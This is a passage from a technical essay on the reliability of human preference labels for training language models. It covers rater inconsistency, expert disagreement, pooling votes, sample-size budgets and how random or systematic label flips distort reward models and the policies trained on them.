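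In PRISM, the collection of live conversations that Broukhim and colleagues also used, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as failures of the rating task, and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

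These 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to have a preference. They couldn't imagine one for greetings, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. But people in PRISM scored responses during a conversation, and the same greeting may have looked worse beside a better one.

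Indifference alone doesn't explain the scores for the greeting either. A person who thinks two responses are equally good will choose between them at random, but should give both roughly the same rating. A rating that moves from 10 to 100 suggests inattention, a changed context or a different use of the scale.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. The pairs varied in an interesting way:

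| Requests with the same meaning | Average harm ratings | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering software to find weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Executives' education at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

For the software requests, the changes went in both directions and canceled out, as noise would. One version of the reactor request scored 15 points higher on average, so the wording shifted people's scores in the same direction, and adding more raters wouldn't remove that difference.

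### The filter that changed the majority's judgment

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured each person's inconsistency across the whole PluriHarms dataset. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated the variance of a person's ratings within each theme. They divided this by the variance expected for the same number of requests drawn at random from all those the person had rated. A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings were about as scattered within a theme as across all the requests they rated.

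People with a lower ratio tended to give higher harm ratings (correlation −0.65). According to the paper, filtering out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests and moved the average rating by more than 13 points.

The 13.19 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points. The 18.6% comes from simulations in which five raters vote on each request. An appendix reports that 17 requests changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't explain how these counts produce 18.6%. Using a random half of the raters would also reverse some close votes, and the paper doesn't report how many.

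The larger problem is that the ratio compares ratings of different requests, which may deserve different ratings, rather than repeated ratings of the same request. Suppose five requests about self-harm range from advice on prevention to instructions. One rater gives all five a harm rating of 90, and another gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second rater has the higher variance within the theme, even if they would give the same ratings next week. Some of the people who looked inconsistent may just have made finer distinctions. That might also explain why they gave lower average ratings than people who rated everything on a sensitive subject as harmful.

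### What inconsistency says about preference

Even with true repeats, a changed answer doesn't prove that a person has no preference. A rater who chooses A 75% of the time is at the edge of the indifference band and has a real preference for A, but will contradict their previous answer 37.5% of the time. A rater who chooses A 60% of the time will do so 48% of the time, close to the 50% rate of someone with no preference.

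Ghafouri and colleagues accept this point. They write that choosing A in 75% of contexts is a measurable weak preference and that training on it can be defensible. But they object that a model of random choice doesn't distinguish a person with a weak preference from one who has no preference or one who responds to something irrelevant, such as the wording or the order.

Showing a rater the same pair many times in random order can help separate indifference from a weak preference and from order effects, if the analyst looks at which response the rater favors as well as how often the rater switches. A rater with no preference will choose response A about half the time, and one with a weak preference for A will choose it more often. A rater who responds to the order will choose A mainly when it comes first.

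But this takes far more data than most projects collect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. Even with 20 repeats, the standard error on self-agreement is about 11 percentage points, so an analyst can't distinguish a rater with no preferences (50% expected self-agreement) from one who picks the response they prefer 75% of the time (62.5%). Removing raters for low self-agreement would therefore discard some weak but valid evidence.

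Repeating comparisons with the same rater cannot distinguish different interpretations of the instructions from different values. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will each answer consistently, as will two raters whose values differ. Clearer instructions might resolve the disagreement over "helpful" but would not resolve a difference in values.

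### Three psychiatrists

Experts can disagree consistently even after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages, using eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practicing with the scales and discussing their differences. Even so, the reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the scale.

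Reliability was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response set out the chatbot's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, while psychiatrist A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. Interviews showed that the gap came from different standards. C gave a high score only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

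Neither psychiatrist was careless or indifferent, since each could state a rule that matched their scores. The rating data alone are less conclusive, because nobody rated a response twice. Jafari and colleagues emphasize that C gave a 2 for boundaries in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4. But C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so this mostly shows that C was strict, not that C disliked the responses A liked.

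In a preference comparison on boundaries, C would usually have called two responses equal, because both would have scored 2. Differences in strictness lower the reliability of ratings but cancel out in comparisons. The study gives strong evidence that experts apply different standards and weaker evidence that they would rank responses in opposite orders.

A reliability model would wrongly treat this disagreement as rater error. With only three raters, it would rate whichever of A and C agreed more often with psychiatrist B as accurate and the other as unreliable. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for a similar reason, since a score halfway between A's and C's standards matches no psychiatrist's judgment.

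### Labels that contradict a robot's reward

In a simulated robotics task, researchers can check human preference labels against the simulator's programmed reward. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, did this with existing human comparisons of short clips of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. People preferred the clip with the lower reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset, whose clips came from human demonstrations, and in 55% in another.

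Yang and colleagues describe these labels as exceptionally noisy, but ordinary noise can't explain why more than 50% of labels would contradict the reward, except by chance. People who can't tell two clips apart and people who click at random will both contradict the reward half the time. Adding attentive people who share the reward's standard would bring the rate below half.

A true contradiction rate of 60% would mean that the labels contain some information about the reward, but in reverse. Raters may have judged something the reward doesn't measure, such as how smooth or natural the movement looks, that tended to go with lower reward in these clips. Or someone may have stored the labels the wrong way around, in which case the 60% contradiction would be 60% agreement. Watching some clips and asking the raters why they chose as they did would help distinguish these explanations.

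With few labels, the excess over 50% may be due to chance. If the true rate is 50%, the standard error with 100 labels is five percentage points, so a result of 60% is two standard errors above half, while a result of 55% is only one and could easily be luck. Ruling out an even split at the usual 95% level takes about 96 labels if the observed rate is 60% and about 384 if it is 55%. It takes more if a few people supplied most of the labels or if many of the clips overlap, because the answers are then not independent.

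## How pooling many raters changes the estimate

Fitting one psychometric function to many raters' answers usually gives a wider indifference band than a typical rater has. Counting the raters' votes on each pair lets the group detect gaps that are too small for individual raters to detect reliably. People easily confuse these effects because both come from using more raters, but they move the threshold in opposite directions.

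### One curve for everyone

Take a rater who follows Thurstone's normal curve and whose impression of the gap varies from one occasion to the next with a standard deviation of 1. This rater picks the better output 75% of the time at a gap of 0.67. (The units are those of the normal curve, so 0.67 here corresponds to 1.10 on the Bradley-Terry scale.)

Now let raters differ in taste. For a pair with an average gap of d, each rater experiences a gap of d + b, where b is that rater's personal leaning and varies between raters with standard deviation τ. If σ is the within-rater standard deviation, the chance that a randomly chosen rater picks A is

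P(A) = Φ(d / √(σ² + τ²)).

With both standard deviations at 1, the denominator is 1.41 and the 75% point moves from 0.67 to 0.95. Each rater still has a band of ±0.67 around their own point of indifference, but those points differ between raters, so the pooled curve has a wider band. Recruiting more raters makes the estimate of 0.95 more precise but doesn't move it towards 0.67.

Pooling has a different effect when raters share the same tastes but some are more consistent than others. If half of them have a within-rater standard deviation of 0.5 and the other half 2, their thresholds are 0.34 and 1.35. The pooled curve crosses 75% at 0.60, below the average of the two. It also has an odd shape. At a gap of 2, the more consistent raters are almost never wrong, but the others are still wrong 16% of the time, and an analyst could easily mistake those errors for lapses.

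### Counting votes on one pair

If five raters judge a pair independently and each is right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 35%, that four are right 26%, and that all five are right 8%. A majority is therefore right 68% of the time. Larger groups do better, and the gap they need becomes smaller:

| Raters | Majority right, if each rater is right 60% of the time | Bradley-Terry gap at which the majority is right 75% of the time |
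|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.10 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.58 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.27 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.13 |

Pooling raters divides the threshold by roughly the square root of their number. In the biography example, a rater picked the cleaner text 62% of the time when the two texts differed by one planted error. A majority of twenty-five such raters would pick it about 90% of the time, even though one error is less than half of each rater's own threshold.

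Both effects can appear in the same data. With σ and τ both at 1, a single rater's threshold is 0.67, the pooled curve's threshold is 0.95, and a majority vote of 25 raters reaches 75% at a gap of 0.24. A paper that reports "the threshold" of a group without specifying which one could be off by a factor of four.

When tastes differ, though, the majority is "right" only in the sense that it finds the output more people prefer.

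### Errors that raters share

The table assumes that one rater's mistake says nothing about the next rater's. In practice, the same feature of a pair may mislead several people at once. If their errors correlate at ρ, the average of n impressions has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). The second term vanishes as the group grows but the first stays, so the group's sensitivity, relative to one rater's, is

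√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)),

which levels off at 1/√ρ. If each rater alone is right 60% of the time, averaging their impressions gives:

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 68% | 65% |
| 25 | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| 100 | 99% | 78% | 68% |
| No limit | 100% | 79% | 68% |

The figures for ρ = 0 are higher than those for majority votes because a vote doesn't record how strong each rater's impression was. At a correlation of 0.3, the first five raters provide most of the benefit that any number of raters could.

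A bias that all raters share is worse than this, because it pushes their choices in a predictable direction. Suppose raters favor long answers so much that, when the shorter answer is better, each picks it only 40% of the time. The majority vote of 25 raters will then pick it about 15% of the time, so adding raters makes the wrong result more likely.

Real groups also lose accuracy when their members put in less effort. In *Signal-Detection Analysis of Group Decision Making*, Sorkin, Hays and West (2001) had groups decide whether a noisy visual display contained a signal. The groups performed as signal detection theory predicted, but larger groups fell further short of the statistical optimum. The researchers attributed this to members putting less effort into their own judgments, not to any failure in combining them. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Group Performance Depends on the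 Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven people voted yes or no on similar displays. They did best under a simple majority rule and worse when a larger majority was required, as ideal groups would.

The loss of effort may not occur among contractors who label text, since they usually work alone. But a rater who knows that four other people will judge the same pair has less reason to read it twice, and the arithmetic above assumes that each rater's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the group.

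### The reliability of an average rating

For ratings on a scale, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n ratings from the reliability r of a single one:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In the study that compared reading with listening, a single rating of a written response had a reliability of 0.241. Averaging the ratings of nine people, about the number who judged each response, raises the reliability to 0.74, so the averages from two separate panels of nine would correlate at 0.74. Reaching 0.9 takes about 28 raters.

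The formula counts everything that raters have in common as signal. If all of them favor longer responses, that preference raises r and makes the average look more trustworthy, so high reliability doesn't rule out shared errors. High reliability also doesn't make an average meaningful. The three psychiatrists' scores for boundaries had a single-rating reliability of 0.087, so reaching 0.9 would take 94 raters under the formula. The average of those 94 ratings would be very stable, but it would still mix standards that the psychiatrists regarded as different.

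### How many votes a small margin needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, asks how many votes it takes to show that people prefer one language model to another. The derivation is short. If a share 1/2 + δ of voters prefers the better model, the observed share from n independent votes has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a winner when the observed margin exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to succeed 90% of the time, the true margin has to lie another 1.28 standard errors above that bar. So δ = (1.96 + 1.28)/(2√n), and

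n ≈ 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ².

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes. A 60–40 preference takes 263 votes and a 55–45 preference takes about 1,050.

Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models and pick the better answer, and from MT-Bench, which has a fixed set of questions. The Arena figures cover the pairs of models that had at least 200 votes after Lee dropped the ties. The votes needed, as Lee gives them, are in brackets:

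| | Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 34 | 15 |
| Median margin | 0.321 (26) | 0.285 (32) |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 (73) | 0.187 (75) |
| 10th percentile | 0.082 (395) | 0.047 (1,175) |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 6 (17.6%) | 3 (20%) |
| Median margin among those pairs | 0.072 (506) | 0.037 (1,878) |

Most of these comparisons were easy. The headline figure is that six of the Arena pairs, or 17.6%, had margins of 0.10 or less, "implying ≥ 500 judgments". The formula gives 263 judgments at a margin of 0.10, and 500 corresponds to the six pairs' median margin of 0.072. Some other budgets in the paper don't match the formula either. Among close pairs in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of votes on generated images, the median margin of 0.045 should require about 1,300 votes, but Lee gives 1,600. For BigCodeArena, where people judge code that they can run, a margin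 of 0.049 should require about 1,090, but Lee gives 1,364. Both of Lee's figures are about a quarter too high, close to what a 95% chance of detection would require. The paper also gives two values for the Arena's 10th-percentile margin, 0.082 and 0.133. These discrepancies don't affect the formula, so a team planning a budget should use it instead of the quoted totals.

I would put less weight on the comparison between the two sources of votes.

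In Lee's table, the MT-Bench margins are smaller than the Arena margins at every level, and a slightly larger share of them are near ties. This contradicts Lee's conclusion that curated questions produce larger margins than open-ended ones. The samples are also so small that Lee's 95% interval for the 10th percentile runs from 0.057 to 0.186 for the Arena and from 0.007 to 0.230 for MT-Bench.

Lee suggests this is because results vary about 1.5 times as much between prompts in the Arena. But nearly every Arena vote on a given pair of models is about a different prompt. With one vote per prompt, all the chance variation between voters counts as variation between prompts, which inflates the Arena's figure.

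Lee allowed for correlation among votes on the same prompt and found that it made no difference, but almost no prompt had two votes, so it could hardly have made one. The check also doesn't cover correlation that arises because the same person cast several votes or because many voters share the same habits. Lee calculates that, at a margin of 0.05, even a correlation of 0.0001 among all the votes raises the number needed from 1,051 to 1,174, and that with a correlation of 0.001 no number of votes is enough.

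Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, but a pilot of that size can only identify easy comparisons, not measure the margin of hard ones. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in 50 votes implies that 731 votes are needed. The standard error on 50 votes is seven percentage points, so the true margin could plausibly be 0.20, which takes 66 votes, or zero, which no number of votes could detect.

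The Arena and MT-Bench margins all compare whole models. A 60–40 result could mean that voters split 60–40 over every pair of answers, or that they all agreed on every pair and one model gave the better answer to 60% of the prompts. We therefore can't tell from the margins how often two individual responses fall within the indifference band.

The formula applies to a single pair of responses if many people vote on it. At the edge of the band, δ is 0.25, and establishing the winner takes about 42 votes. Preference datasets with one to five labels per pair have far fewer, so they can't show which response people prefer on most close pairs. A reward model has to learn from what many such pairs have in common.

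### Reporting a distribution of thresholds

Video compression researchers avoid the pooled curve by reporting how thresholds vary between people. Their satisfied-user ratio is the share of viewers who can't see a difference between the original clip and one compressed to a given level. They calculate it by finding each viewer's threshold and counting how many lie above that level.

*VideoSet* (Wang, Katsavounidis and colleagues, 2017) measured the compression level at which viewers start to notice a difference, using 220 five-second clips at four resolutions. About 800 students took part, with more than 30 for each clip. A student watched two versions of a clip, one after the other, and said whether they differed noticeably. A search procedure then raised or lowered the compression, on a scale from 0 to 51, until it found that student's threshold.

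Thresholds averaged 30.5 (standard deviation 7.5) for a clip of a car driving through a tunnel and 22.6 (standard deviation 4.5) for a dinner scene. If thresholds follow a normal distribution, 75% of them lie above 25.4 for the tunnel and 19.6 for the dinner, which are 0.67 standard deviations below the means. This 75% is a share of people, not the share of one person's answers used to define a discrimination threshold.

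A cautious viewer will seem less perceptive than a bold one, as with a tie button. Each viewer also completed only one search per threshold, so the spread of 7.5 includes both differences between viewers and each viewer's own inconsistency. Separating the two would require each viewer to repeat the searches.

The assumption of a normal distribution is also disputed. At least 93% of the clips passed a normality test in each condition, but with around 30 viewers per clip, the test would miss many departures from normality, and Wang and colleagues had already removed outlying viewers and answers. Zhu, Le Callet and colleagues call the assumption neither practical nor accurate in *On the benefit of parameter-driven approaches* (2022). In *A user model for JND-based video quality assessment* (2018), Wang, Katsavounidis and colleagues propose separating variation between viewers from variation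 between clips, which lets researchers predict the ratio for a particular group of viewers.

A team could report the same kind of distribution for text, such as the share of raters who fail to notice one, two or three planted errors, but this would take a lot of labeling. In the worked example, 200 comparisons from one rater narrowed that rater's threshold only to between 1.7 and 2.9 errors, and a distribution would require dozens of raters.

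### More raters or more pairs

A team with money for 1,000 labels could collect one on each of 1,000 pairs or five on each of 200. For small margins, the evidence in the labels is roughly proportional to their number times δ², where the margin δ is their accuracy minus 50%. If each rater is right 60% of the time, single labels give 1,000 × 0.10² = 10 units of evidence. Majority votes of five are right 68.3% of the time, so 200 of them give 200 × 0.183², or about 6.7 units. Reducing five votes to a winner therefore loses about a third of the evidence. Training on the vote shares keeps all of it, but still covers only a fifth as many pairs.

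This calculation assumes that the pairs cost nothing. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, found that when preparing an item costs something, even labeling every item several times can give a considerable advantage, and that repeating labels on carefully chosen items is generally better. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) instead recommends labeling many items once each when items are cheap, labels are expensive and the workers are good enough. In the experiments of *ActiveLab* (2023), repeat labels appeared vital when more than 20% of labels were wrong.

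These three studies concern classification, where each item has a correct class and a second label can correct a mistake, but a second label on a pair inside the indifference band mostly confirms that the pair is close. Language model outputs are also easy to generate, which favors labeling new pairs over relabeling existing ones.

Recent evidence from related tasks points the same way. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel of annotators will label the emotion in dialogue. In one collection, the first additional vote on an item cut the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. The benefit of each additional vote shrank similarly in the other two collections. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14.

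*Skywork-Reward-V2* offers a warning about quantity alone.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the seed data hardly improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Curation also changed things other than the number of raters per pair, so this is only indirect evidence about pooling. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) compared 5,000 prompts with ten labels each to 50,000 prompts with one label each, but it used a different training method for each dataset, and the labels came from a language model.

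The number of labels per pair and the number of raters are separate decisions. With one label per pair, one person could label all 1,000 pairs, or 1,000 people could label one each. For learning individual preferences, *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives an error bound that is lowest when every label comes from a newly sampled rater. With a fixed set of raters, some error remains however many labels each one provides. But a project can't spot careless raters if each person gives only one label, so in practice it would need to compromise.

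A team needs more raters per item to measure preferences than to train on them. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulates tests between systems and accounts for each rater's habits carrying over from item to item. This adjustment raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

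Teams can also vary the number of raters from pair to pair. Broukhim and colleagues suggest using two raters when an AI judge scores two written responses more than 23 points apart, and three otherwise. This saves one rating in three on the easy pairs, but three raters aren't enough to settle a close one. Lee tested a policy that collects a few votes on each type of prompt, then concentrates on the types with the largest margins. It didn't help on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%, compared with the 5% expected from a test at the 5% level if there were no difference.

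### A majority for a difference that nobody notices

With about 26,000 votes, a team could establish that people choose A over B 51% of the time. Every voter might lean slightly towards A, choosing it 51 times in 100. Or 2% of voters might notice a flaw in B and always choose A, while the other 98% have no preference and guess.

An average rating doesn't show which raters noticed a difference. In *Is there a relationship between Mean Opinion Score (MOS) and Just Noticeable Difference (JND)?*, Zhu, Amirpour and colleagues (2026) had 20 people rate compressed clips from 1 to 5, where 5 meant they saw no flaw and 4 meant they saw one that didn't annoy them. At the level of compression that 75% of viewers can't detect, the average should be 4.75 if those viewers answer 5 and the rest answer 4. The measured average was 4.79, which is close to that but can't establish who noticed a flaw. Only 10.71%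 of the clips were rated significantly differently from the original, so a study of this size would usually miss the difference.

If no single rater can reliably tell two outputs apart, choosing the less popular one once does almost no harm. Small differences can still add up over many steps, for the same reason that indifference isn't transitive. At a gap of 0.27, one rater picks the better output only 57% of the time. Ten improvements of that size, each detectable only by pooling many raters, produce a gap of 2.7, at which one rater picks the better output 94% of the time. If the group's slight preference comes from a shared habit, such as favoring longer answers, the same ten steps produce an answer that is plainly too long.

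## What noisy labels do to a reward model and to the policy trained on it

Most preference datasets have only a few labels per pair, so other raters rarely outvote a mistaken label before training. The easiest mistake to analyze is the random flip, which reverses each label with the same probability ε, regardless of the two outputs. Careless clicks produce errors that are close to random flips.

### Random flips shrink the gaps

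If raters prefer A with probability p, the share of recorded labels in favor of A is

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε.

Bradley-Terry training fits the recorded share, so the reward model learns the log-odds of this number instead of the log-odds of p. At a true gap of 2, raters prefer A 88% of the time. With a flip rate of 0.2, only 73% of the labels favor A, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.99. The same calculation for other gaps and flip rates gives:

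| True gap | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Largest possible | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

If the labels' flip rate ε is below 50%, the reward model still gives the better output the higher score, but the gap between the two scores shrinks. Small gaps shrink to about 1 − 2ε times their original size. Large gaps shrink proportionally more, because at most a fraction 1 − ε of the labels can favor the better output, which caps the learned gap at ln((1 − ε)/ε).

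Flips also make the indifference band look wider. At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the better output wins 75% of the recorded labels only when the true gap reaches 2.40. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which amounts to a flip rate of 0.05.

### When the formula fails

The formula describes a reward model that has plenty of data, can represent the recorded shares and doesn't memorize individual labels. Real reward models can violate all three conditions.

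Label flips at rate ε cut a preference margin from δ to (1 − 2ε)δ, and the number of votes needed to establish a margin is proportional to the inverse of its square. A 60–40 preference that takes 263 votes without flips therefore takes about 730 at ε = 0.2 and about 6,600 at ε = 0.4. In a theorem that Im and Li (2025) proved for DPO and two related methods in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, the number of examples needed also grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors. It grows further when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example overlap.

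In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on questions about two behaviors, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. The model represented the two sides of one behavior, "willingness to make acausal trades", much further apart than the two sides of the other, "desire to remove safety precautions". More labels could be flipped before accuracy fell on the well-separated behavior. A smaller Llama model separated both behaviors less and tolerated fewer flips, so separation depends on the model as well as the data. Label noise can therefore easily keep a model from learning a difference that people find obvious if the model represents the two outputs almost identically.

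Flips can also make a reward model rank outputs in the wrong order, even when most labels for each pair favor the better output. Suppose output C scores 1.5 more than A, D scores 1.5 more than C, and D scores 3.2 more than B. A is then better than B by 0.2. At ε = 0.2, the gaps of 1.5 shrink to 0.80 and the gap of 3.2 shrinks to 1.25. A reward model trained only on those three pairs will put B ahead of A by more than 0.3, because the large gap shrank by a greater proportion than the small ones.

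Errors on lopsided pairs can spread to other pairs even when no labels are flipped. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) considers a dataset in which A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that A beats B 67% of the time. If imperfect training shifts A's win rate over C to 98.01%, the prediction for A over B falls to 50%. If it shifts that rate to 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% by the paper's formula, although the paper reports 96%. A flip rate of only 1% would turn a 99% preference into a 98% one.

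A network that memorizes labels does not follow the formula. If each pair has one label and training continues long enough, a large network can learn each flipped pair individually and give it a large gap in the wrong direction. The gaps on the training pairs then grow instead of shrinking. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that reward models tend to memorize wrong patterns in this way.

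How much a reward model memorizes depends on how long it trains, and developers often keep training short. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, recorded the loss on every pair over repeated passes through a dataset. On some pairs the loss stayed high throughout, so the reward model had not memorized those labels. On others the loss fluctuated and the model's predictions were close to random. The researchers read the second group and found many pairs in which people also struggle to tell the two responses apart.

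### Noise that depends on the pair

Honest raters make most of their mistakes on close pairs, which is also where a small habit has the most influence. Suppose raters slightly favor long answers, enough to choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that habit is worth 0.41. The next table gives its effect when the shorter answer is the better one:

| Quality gap in favor of the shorter answer | Chosen by raters without the habit | Chosen by raters with the habit |
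|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 67% |
| 3 | 95% | 93% |

At a gap of 0.2, the habit makes most of the labels wrong, and collecting more labels wouldn't correct this. The reward model also learns that length is worth 0.41 and adds this amount to the longer answer's score in every pair, not only in close ones.

When raters have no such habit, an even split correctly records that two outputs are equally good. Random flips don't change an even split on average, because they reverse about as many votes on one side as on the other. Labels on equally good outputs may be poor value for money, but on average they don't push the scores in any direction.

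But the average is reliable only with enough data. With 1,000 pairs of equal outputs and one label for each, the share of labels that match a given feature of the text has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If an analyst checks 1,000 unrelated features, such as whether an answer mentions a wedding, about three will match the labels more than 54.7% or less than 45.3% of the time by chance. A reward model can learn these coincidences as if they were raters' preferences.

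Studies of label noise often don't separate honest labels from errors. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) treats a large reward model as the true standard and counts a label as noise if it contradicts that model. In one of the paper's three kinds of noise, each label is drawn with probability σ(d/γ), where d is the gap in the true scores and γ controls the randomness. At γ = 1, these labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as honest raters' labels would. Interpolating between the paper's settings gives an estimate that about 21% of such labels on summaries and 29% on chatbot dialogues would count as noise. Im and Li define "uncertain" labels by the same formula, but analyze them separately from mislabeled ones.

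*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reversed 30% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early chatbot data, choosing either the closest pairs (those with the smallest reward gaps) or the clearest (those with the largest). Reversing the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models trained. The smaller model then ranked the two responses differently from the model trained on the original labels on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest pairs were reversed.

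This is surprising, because a label on a close pair should carry little evidence and so do little damage when it is wrong. The clearest pairs may have features in common with many other pairs, whose labels outweigh the reversed ones, while finer distinctions may lack that support. Wu also reversed every label in the chosen group. Raters who can't tell two outputs apart still label about half of such pairs correctly, so his experiment is closer to raters sharing a strong habit than to ordinary indifference.

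Raters are unlikely to catch such reversals themselves. In another part of the study, 50 people chose between two chatbot responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the page showed the rejected response as the one they had picked, and they objected only 9% of the time. The page didn't show the response they had actually picked, so this was partly a test of memory. People who forget which response they chose may still have had a good reason for choosing it.

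### Flipping labels on purpose

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured the effect of random label flips by adding them to four existing datasets and training reward models of between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. The paper calls all four datasets extremely resistant to noise.

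The share of accuracy a reward model keeps after labels are flipped understates the damage, because guessing is already right half the time. If the model was 70% accurate before the flips, keeping 78.9% of that accuracy leaves it at 55%, so it has lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95.4% leaves it at 67%, a loss of about a sixth of that advantage.

Shen and colleagues also observed the shrinking gaps. As they flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%. This happened to improve calibration, because the models had been overconfident. On one dataset, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

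Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with a Llama 3 model of 3 billion parameters. They tested it on held-out labels from the same source and on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is known to be better:

| Training data | Test | No flips added | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Held-out labels | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
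| UltraFeedback | Held-out labels | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8% | 70.2% | 66.5% |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

On the same benchmark, flipping 40% of the labels lowered the score of the reward model trained on HH-RLHF by about two points and that of the model trained on the carefully curated Skywork data by 23 points. A dataset can look resistant to noise because its reward model scored lower to begin with. The paper also cites an estimate that 20% to 30% of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy before any flips are added.

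Wrong labels in the test set hide some of the damage too. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, a reward model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly will score 70%, and a ten-point drop in its real accuracy will appear as a five-point drop. Disagreement between raters lowers the highest score a model can reach in the same way.

Wu trained two reward models on HH-RLHF, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, flipping up to half of the labels. At a flip rate of 10%, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Its average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much sooner, halving at a flip rate of 16.3%. The larger model's gap halved at 32.6%. If the larger model had fitted the recorded label shares exactly, its gap would have halved by a flip rate of 25%, so it didn't fit them exactly. Wu suggests that its greater capacity made it more robust.

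Flipping half the labels left them with no information, but the resulting model's scores still weren't random. They correlated with response length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the model trained on unaltered labels. The gaps between scores were tiny, but any method that picks the highest-scoring response would still tend to pick a long one.

Flip rates from different papers aren't always comparable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains on graded answers, reports that corrupting 25% of labels lowered RewardBench accuracy only from 84.3% to 80.4%. But corrupting all of the labels gave roughly chance accuracy, which implies that corrupted labels were randomized rather than reversed. With two possible answers, randomizing 25% of labels reverses only about 12.5% of all labels.

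### From scores to a policy

The policy's usual objective is its average score minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score, and then rescales the results to add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by

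e^((rA − rB)/β).

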